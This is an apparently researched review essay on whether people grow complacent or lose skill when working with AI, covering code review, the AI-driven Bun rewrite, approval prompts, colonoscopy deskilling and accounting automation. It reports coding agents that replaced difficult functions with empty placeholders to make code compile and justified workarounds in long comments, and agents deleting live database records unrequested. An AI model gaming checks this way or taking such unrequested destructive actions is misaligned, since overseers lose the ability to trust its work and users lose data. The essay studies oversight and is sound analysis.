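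Part of this loss may have come from having more code to remember, since the median participant with AI completed more than twice as much of the task. Forgetting how a function works is also different from overlooking an error in it, but people who don't understand their code will find it harder to judge. A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic likewise found that using an assistant impaired understanding and debugging.

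Much of the code that scientists write never goes through formal testing or review. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 868 scientists who program, nearly all in the United States. Among those who used AI, people who reported typically accepting more lines of generated code at once also felt that the tool made them more productive (a correlation of 0.31). This was the strongest single predictor of perceived productivity in the survey, but it explained only about 10% of the variation. Less experienced programmers also felt more productive, as did people who seldom used practices such as testing and code review.

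The paper's original title, *More code, less validation*, claimed more than the survey measured. This part of the survey did not cover validation, and someone who accepts 100 lines at once may still test them carefully afterwards. A few respondents described generating a large program skeleton that they intended to revise heavily. Others may accept more lines because the tool works well on their kind of problem, which would also make them more productive. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot connect perceived productivity with correct code.

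The same survey asked AI users to describe one recent task and how they had decided the result was acceptable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) classified 506 of these accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. Respondents could mention more than one method, but about half mentioned only one.

| How respondents checked the AI's code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
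| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

Running code reveals errors that make it crash, but not, for instance, that merging two tables has duplicated some rows and shifted every average the scientist then calculates. Scientists are particularly vulnerable to such errors because they often don't know in advance what the right answer looks like. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of the errors that the automatic checks missed.

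However, the table probably understates how much the scientists checked. The researchers counted a method only if the respondent mentioned it, so someone who read the code but wrote "I ran it and it worked" would be counted only as having run it. Many of the tasks were also small. If a scientist asks for a bar chart with a different colour for each bar, looking at the chart is a good check. The shortage of tests may not be an effect of AI either, since only 28.7% of these scientists regularly used unit tests (automatic checks of individual parts of a program) in their work.

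More worryingly, O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable association between respondents' confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output and the checking methods they reported. Respondents who trusted the tool more, or felt more capable of managing without it, tended to be more confident. These findings add to the doubts about selective reliance, because people's confidence gives little indication of how they checked.

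Experienced and inexperienced programmers also reported much the same methods of checking, though the less experienced trusted the tool more than themselves and the more experienced did the opposite. There is little sign in these accounts that experience leads people to use more thorough methods, but the categories are coarse, and an expert who reads the code may notice much that a beginner would miss.

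### Reviewing a finished change

In most software companies, a programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before merging it into the shared code. This practice long predates AI, so company records can show whether it has changed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

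The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the level of early 2025. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, is 1.46 times. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

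| Measure | Earlier | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

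The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. If 89% is about right for early 2025, the number of changes without human review grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of limited attention, because reviewers did about as much seemingly careful work as before and gave the rest less attention.

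It does not establish complacency, though. The company moved much of the reviewing to software and, late in the study, began approving some changes automatically, so part of the decline in human review resulted from management decisions. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may also have read all 61 lines and found nothing wrong. Most importantly, nobody knows how many faults the AI-written changes contained, or therefore how much checking they warranted.

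Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-authored changes more than others. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored were just as likely to receive a human review. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The extra time could reflect careful reading or a longer queue. The company chose which changes to label, so the labelled ones may have been simpler or harder than the rest.

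*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader sample of pull requests from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

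This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Review rates were lowest for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout. But the rate for these contributors was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. People who already worked with little review may have been the quickest to adopt agents.

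*Comprehension Audits* also found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, and suggests that they were paying less attention. That measure is hard to interpret when AI writes longer code. If the same change takes twice as many lines and the reviewer still makes three comments, the rate halves even though the reviewer has done just as much.

Human review became thinner at He and colleagues' company, but the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Automated review may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the AI may have written better code, so the fall does not show that the missing human review had caught few faults.

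But the revert rate can also stay steady while faults become much more common, because developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a problem and traced it to that change. Suppose 4% of merged changes contain a serious fault, and developers find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%, and another 2% of changes contain a fault that nobody has noticed. Now suppose review gets worse and 8% of merged changes are faulty. Developers no longer read the code, so they find and revert only a quarter of the faulty changes. The revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault has tripled to 6%.

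Developers can also fix a faulty change instead of reverting it, and AI has made such fixes easier to write. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The records do not show whether these fixes repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for or new ones that AI introduced.

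The researchers looked for new faults by checking whether programmers had to return to their AI-authored changes. Within a week of merging one, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same collection of code than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, so they were apparently busier in general rather than having unusually many faults to repair. This result is reassuring about faults that show up within days, but it is weak evidence about security holes or confusing code, which may take months to cause trouble.

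The merge rate is even less informative, because a reviewer who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong approves the change, and so does one who never looks. He and colleagues call the rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. They take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but accept that they cannot rule out slower damage. To estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, someone would have to inspect a sample of merged changes independently or insert known errors into the code before review.

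### When nobody can read the whole change

Some AI-written changes are too large for anyone to read. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand. He has an interest in presenting the project as a success, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of one of its models.

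The finished change added more than a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, he would have had to read more than 60 lines a minute, day and night. At the peak, 64 instances of Claude ran at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner supervised the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one, and checked the resulting guide himself. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. While the agents worked, he read their output and changed their instructions when he found a recurring fault. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of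 explanation.

To check the code itself, he relied on tests and on other instances of Claude. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, each checking that the program gives a particular result. The tests were in a third language, so they could run on both the old and the new version. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and the agents eventually got the whole suite to pass on all six platforms. At least two instances of Claude also reviewed each piece of work. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the instance that had written it, and their instructions were to assume that the change was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

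This approach suits a translation unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, and people had built up the tests before the AI wrote any code. An agent that writes both a new feature and its tests can misunderstand the request and then test for the wrong behaviour. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an account in a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely concludes that anyone copying the method needs an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well, but few projects have both.

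Even a test suite with a million assertions leaves gaps. The Zig version had the same suite and still suffered from the memory leaks and crashes that led Sumner to replace it. Rust prevents many such faults automatically, but passing the tests shows only that the new program matches the old one in the cases somebody thought to test. The AI reviewers are the same model as the AI that wrote the code, so they may share its blind spots. Sumner gives examples of faults they caught, but these don't show how many they missed. Clinicians' audits of their own AI-written notes have the same limitation.

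Not reading every line was therefore reasonable in this case, and any engineer would have had to do the same. But an engineer who relies on tests can still be complacent by assuming that they cover more than they do. Mitchell and colleagues cited a finding that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. The engineer has to know which behaviour the tests leave out, which is hard to judge without understanding the program well.

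### Answering approval prompts

A bad command from a coding agent can do damage immediately, by deleting files or sending private code to a public website. An approval prompt lets the user stop the command before it runs. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and took this as a sign that many users click through without reading.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users check the commands they approve. If 30 out of 1,000 prompts ask for something the user should refuse, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A user who pays no attention and rejects 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the 30 bad commands on average. If fewer than 3% of the commands are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

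Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time, but this doesn't establish whether they check the AI's work either. A user can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach or have thought of something to add. They seldom have a similar reason to refuse a harmless command that lists the files in a folder.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. This may be a sensible way to avoid pointless interruptions when someone is working on a disposable copy of a project, but someone with access to a company's live database loses their one chance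 to intervene.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew which command was dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with the agent in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

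Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way. This is an actual catch rate, which almost none of the other evidence on programmers provides, and it is very low. It is also much harder to dismiss than the 97%, because every tester had one command they should have stopped.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found among people watching for rare signals. In both cases, people repeat the same check and almost always find nothing.

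People in the gauge experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues could miss a fault because they were looking at another part of the screen. An approval prompt, by contrast, stops the agent until the user answers, so the testers had the command in front of them when they approved it. They could still approve it without reading it.

After 50 safe commands, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be safe. Whether it is also reasonable to stop reading them depends on how much damage a dangerous one could do. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each takes five seconds, the user spends about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous command. That is worthwhile if the command would erase a company's customer records, but a poor use of time if it would delete a temporary file.

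The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers rather than a change in their behavior. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures of 17% and 5% come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and may be more likely to have passed 50 before the dangerous command appeared. Choosing at random when it appeared would make the comparison fair, but Anthropic does not report whether it did this or how many testers were in each group.

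A decline in vigilance also cannot explain most of the failure. About 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it, before they had much time to grow tired or complacent. Some may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command or may have assumed it could do no real damage in a test environment. Anthropic's figures do not separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. Shorter sessions would help a tired user but not one who cannot recognise a dangerous command.

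Evidence from real projects is less precise. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious damage that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Some of these commands may have run without a prompt because a rule the user had written earlier allowed them. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, the figure does not show how common such damage is in ordinary use.

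Anthropic published these findings to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check by default, so it had a commercial reason to want prompts to look ineffective. The figures may still be right, but nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment, and a competitor whose prompts are designed differently might get a different result.

The testers also had no project of their own to lose. Developers whose own work is at risk have more reason to read each command, and they know better which files matter. But according to Anthropic, developers may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so a busy developer could, in a single morning, answer more prompts than it took for the testers' catch rate to fall to 5%.

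## Whether experienced professionals lose skill

Recovering a forgotten skill takes longer than correcting a lapse in checking, since a developer who has been approving commands without reading them can start reading them again at any time. Losing skill would also make people worse at checking, as Mitchell and colleagues argued.

To show that professionals have lost skill, researchers need to know how well those professionals worked before they had the tool. Casner and colleagues had no such record for the airline pilots they studied. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, which compared Polish endoscopists' unaided work before and after their clinics introduced AI. Studies in Japan and Norway covered longer periods and found no decline.

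### Fewer adenomas in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced CADe software in late November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the equipment automatically switched the software on or off depending on the date of the colonoscopy, so the endoscopists kept doing many colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

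The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex and for alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Several of the researchers had received fees from Olympus, which makes the software, so any commercial interest would have favoured a different result.

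The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to turn into cancer, in both periods, with an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy in the first and 0.063 in the second. This suggests that they mainly missed less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, too few to compare.

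### Other reasons the rate could have fallen

The patients in the two periods differed in sex and age. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. The endoscopists found adenomas in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women, so the extra men should have raised the ADR by about half a percentage point. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the ADR, because the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to explain the drop, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests.

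Unrecorded differences are a more serious problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The additional patients may have had less urgent complaints and fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues compared patients by their reason for having a colonoscopy and found a lower ADR in every category. However, none of these declines was significant on its own, and the reason was unknown for 37% of patients.

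The endoscopists may also have been busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a tighter schedule or fatigue could have lowered the detection rate. However, the suspension also removed screening work, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long they spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they do most of their searching.

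A comparison group of endoscopists who never received the software would have helped with all these problems, since they would have faced the same season and the same suspension. The nearest substitute is the later colonoscopies done with the software on. Their ADR was 25.3%, which was higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the 28.4% from before the endoscopists had any software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower both later rates, or the endoscopists may have begun to search less thoroughly whether the software was on or off. After adjustment, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence for either explanation.

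Budzyń and colleagues offer a third interpretation, that randomised trials of CADe may have overstated its benefit. The trials compare colonoscopies with and without the software, and using it may make endoscopists worse at the unaided ones. If so, Appiah's comparison of the loss in Poland with the gain in the trials counts part of the loss as a gain. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking each trial, because the endoscopists doing the unaided colonoscopies may never have used AI.

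The drop also varied widely between centres, as the study's counts show.

| Centre | ADR before the software | ADR without AI afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

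Without Centre 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that chance could explain. The decline was also uneven between individuals. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Their sex probably had nothing to do with this. The women started with a much higher rate, and a few people with unusually good results in the autumn could have produced most of the difference.

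In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Shazia Siddique concludes that some of the highest performers can perform worse after exposure to AI. But the highest scorers in any group tend to score lower when measured again, simply by chance, as the six most able mammogram readers may have done. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large declines at the best centres. It explains the overall decline less convincingly, because nobody chose the four centres for strong results that autumn.

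### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. After excluding many patients, such as emergency cases and people with known polyps, the researchers matched each patient examined with CADe to a similar one examined without it. This left 4,712 patients, half in each group.

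Okumura and colleagues divided the endoscopists into high detectors, whose adenoma detection rate (ADR) had been at least 25% before the computer-aided detection (CADe) software arrived, and low detectors. They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below an expected rate. When the total is plotted, a lasting change in performance appears as a bend in the line. In colonoscopies without CADe, high detectors maintained a higher ADR and low detectors showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that detection without the software did not decline.

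Three years is a much better test of lasting deskilling than three months. But a longer study leaves more time for other changes, such as endoscopists improving through experience or training, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. Like the Polish study, this one had no group of endoscopists without access to the software. The matched patients were only a quarter of the 18,962 who had a colonoscopy at the centre during the study.

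An ADR can also stay the same while endoscopists overlook the growths that matter most, because finding one tiny adenoma counts as much as finding a large one. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) noted that endoscopists had found significantly fewer adenomas of 6 mm or more with CADe than without it. With CADe, they had also found fewer high-grade adenomas, whose cells look closest to cancer, and about half as many invasive cancers. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths.

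Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 72 high-grade adenomas in the CADe group against 79 in the other, and 16 cancers against 31. The groups did not differ significantly in advanced growths overall (4.1% against 4.7%). The cancers averaged about 2 cm in diameter, and they argued that the groups probably differed in ways the matching had not captured. This is plausible, because even a distracted endoscopist should rarely overlook a growth that size.

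The reply's percentages make the differences look larger than its counts do. It gives rates of 3.0% and 4.6% for high-grade adenomas, but with 2,356 patients in each group, its counts of 72 and 79 would be 3.1% and 3.4%, which are close. The counts of 16 and 31 cancers would be 0.7% and 1.3%. That difference is harder to dismiss, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 25.

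Randomised trials are better evidence on whether CADe distracts endoscopists from serious growths. Zhou cites a meta-analysis in which endoscopists found advanced growths slightly more often with the software (12.7%) than without it (11.5%). In any case, the letter concerns what endoscopists miss while the software is on. In the Japanese study, endoscopists found the larger growths at least as often when the software was off, which does not suggest they had lost the ability to find them.

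### Why the results might differ

In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues compared the months just before the software arrived with the months just after, while in Japan, Okumura and colleagues looked for a trend over three years. If endoscopists became less careful in the first few weeks and then stayed at that level, the Polish comparison would detect the drop, but a search for a steady decline might not. The endoscopists' starting level does not seem to explain the different results, because detection rates in Poland fell most at the centres where they had been highest, whereas in Japan the high detectors did best.

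A third study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), measured what happens after the software is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Six of them had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. Norway's quality register records whether an endoscopist finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so Pedersen and colleagues used that measure instead of the ADR.

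| Phase | Colonoscopies by experienced endoscopists | Share with a polyp of at least 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Before CADe | 1,075 | 28.3% |
| With CADe | 1,088 | 26.7% |
| After CADe | 1,045 | 27.2% |

Three of the six did better after using CADe than before, and three did worse. The odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the last phase than in the first, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the lower end, the detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial cannot rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland, although it gives no sign of one.

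The Norwegian measure would also have missed a decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland stayed steady, which suggests that most of the decline there was in small growths. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it. The software came on automatically in Poland, but the Norwegian endoscopists had to turn it on themselves, and most of the late-career endoscopists whom Barkun and colleagues interviewed had stopped doing so.

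Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. The effect in Poland might therefore have disappeared once the endoscopists stopped using AI. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so this is not simply a dispute between rival groups.

### Lost ability or less effort

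A decline that disappears as soon as the tool is gone is not deskilling in the usual sense. An endoscopist who has lost ability fails to recognise a flat, pale adenoma even when looking at it. One who makes less effort could recognise it but moves the endoscope past too quickly. Both miss the adenoma, but a clinic could address reduced effort by requiring a minimum withdrawal time, while lost ability would require retraining.

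The Polish results fit reduced effort better than lost skill. Osmani doubts that endoscopists with nearly three decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. They also had plenty of opportunity to practise, since they performed 648 (47%) of the study's 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI. With the software on, an endoscopist still steers the instrument and examines the bowel.

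Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI left the endoscopists less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it, which would be a change in attitude more than a loss of ability. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when they watched colonoscopies with AI. That experiment measured how people search with the software on, so it does not show that the habit persists when the software is off. If the habit does persist, the Polish endoscopists searched less carefully than before even though they knew the software was off.

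In experiments outside medicine, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people did better with an AI assistant, but their performance dropped sharply when the researchers took it away after 10 to 15 minutes. That is too short a time to lose an established ability, so participants had probably become less willing to keep trying. However, they were not professionals doing their own work.

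Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to estimate ability more directly. Their participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help, and the researchers varied the cost of asking. People who asked for help did worse afterwards, and their scores with help overstated their ability. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability before and after, and found that those who had done more of the reasoning themselves gained more. But the model infers ability from performance, so a participant who had stopped trying would also look less able.

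To distinguish lost skill from reduced effort in endoscopy, researchers could test endoscopists when they are likely to try their hardest. For example, endoscopists could watch recorded colonoscopies in which experts had already located every polyp, and press a key whenever they saw one. They would take the test before their clinic introduced AI and again a year later with new recordings, knowing both times that it was a test. The recordings would play at the same speed for everyone, so nobody could rush. Endoscopists at clinics without AI would take the same tests, to show whether the second set of recordings was harder.

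If the AI users' scores on the video test fell relative to the others', they would have lost some ability to recognise polyps. If their scores held up but they found fewer adenomas in their own patients on days without AI, lower effort would be the better explanation, and withdrawal times and eye tracking in the clinic could confirm it. However, a video test does not measure how well an endoscopist steers the instrument to see behind the folds of the bowel.

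Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which endoscopists switch between periods with and without AI in a random order. Such trials could establish whether AI causes the decline, but if they measured only the adenoma detection rate, they would not show whether endoscopists had lost ability or were making less effort. The speed of recovery would offer a clue, because effort could return within days of endoscopists learning that the software was gone for good, whereas a lost ability would return only with practice.

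### Developers who do not want to work without AI

Evidence on experienced programmers is less direct. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews experiments on AI and unaided performance and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. The programming experiment it discusses, by Shen and Tamkin, tested people using an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code), so it measured learning rather than the loss of existing skill. A test of deskilling would measure how well developers do familiar work without AI, before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with developers who had used it little.

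A recent experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, might seem to provide such evidence. It followed a study from the first half of 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study (METR, 2026). The developers, whose median experience was ten years, listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

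METR had trouble recruiting participants. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

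This is evidence of developers' preferences, not of lost skill. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber, but people who get used to a faster method can still use the slower one, at least for a while. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Those tasks may always have taken 20 hours by hand, and a developer who had lost no skill would still have good reason to avoid them. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour, so some of those who refused might have accepted the old rate.

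METR's estimates of how much AI speeds people up don't show whether developers have lost skill either. For the ten developers who returned from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks developers probably benefit more from AI than they did a year earlier, but this could be because the tools improved or because the developers became slower without them. Better tools are the more likely reason, given how much coding agents improved in 2025. Comparing the developers' unaided times in the two studies would not reveal a loss of skill, because they chose their own tasks and, in the second study, held back some of those they least wanted to do by hand.

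### Accountants after a decade of automation

Most of these studies cover a few months to three years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a much longer reliance on automation, at a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than ten years, specialised software had done most of the company's accounting for fixed assets, such as calculating how much value equipment loses each year. In 2015, the company replaced the software with a general accounting system that left accountants to do these calculations by hand, usually in a spreadsheet.

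The accountants struggled to relearn the work, and those interviewed thought they were likely to make mistakes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing what something is from knowing how to do it. An accountant may remember what it means to write off an asset but not the steps. People can usually explain the first kind of knowledge, but the second is largely intuitive, so an accountant could discuss the subject confidently without being able to do the work.

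The loss went unnoticed while the software was running. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how growing reliance on automation made both workers and the organisation complacent. Workers became less aware of what the system was doing, did less to maintain their competence and paid less attention to whether the output was right. Complacency and deskilling can therefore reinforce each other, since people who check less get less practice, which makes checking harder.

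The study is weaker evidence of how much skill people lost. The researchers conducted 18 interviews between November 2016 and April 2017, more than a year after the company had decided to drop the software. They had no test of the accountants' skill from before the automation. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the software, and only two of those worked on fixed assets. Both strongly disliked the company's decision, which had given them a lot of tedious work. Some of their difficulty may have come from building a new manual process, which would have been hard even for a practiced accountant.

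Earlier research on workplace software is also divided. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who relied on decision aids for a long time knew less about auditing, but also one in which business-planning software did not deskill its users. In another study they cite, workers knew less about the task but more about the system, and their performance came to depend mainly on their knowledge of the system. Developers who write less code but get better at directing agents may be making the same trade, which works well as long as the agents are available.

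For over a decade, the accountants' software left them almost nothing to do by hand, while the Polish endoscopists still examined every patient and did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. A lasting loss of ability is therefore more plausible among the accountants. Programmers who accept occasional suggestions are closer to the endoscopists, and those who have delegated nearly all coding to agents are closer to the accountants, although they may still design the software and investigate its faults. Few programmers have delegated that much for more than a year or two, so it is too early to know what they could still do without an agent after ten years.

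## Whether learners fail to gain skill

The Finnish accountants had once done their calculations by hand, so they had a skill to relearn when they lost the software. A trainee who joined while it was running would have had no earlier skill to recover. This is the difference between deskilling and never-skilling. The skill a learner never gains may be the one needed to supervise the tool. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, describes trainees losing opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. A resident who always sees the software's reading of a scan first gets less practice at reading scans, but will later be responsible for noticing the software's errors.

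*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms and a third, mis-skilling, which means learning something false from a tool's errors. A never-skilled resident cannot read a certain kind of scan, while a mis-skilled one misreads it and may feel sure of the answer.

Never-skilling is also harder to detect, because learners have no earlier results to compare against. Researchers need to compare them with similar learners who don't use the tool, and such learners are becoming hard to find.

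### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on programmers. In the first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter warnings. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

The 52 participants learned Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. All of them wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. Twenty-nine had been coding for seven years or more and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the study, describes the participants as mostly junior. The study is therefore more about learning on the job than about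 learning to program.

After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. The first printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the second retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half the participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers also told them to work as fast as they could.

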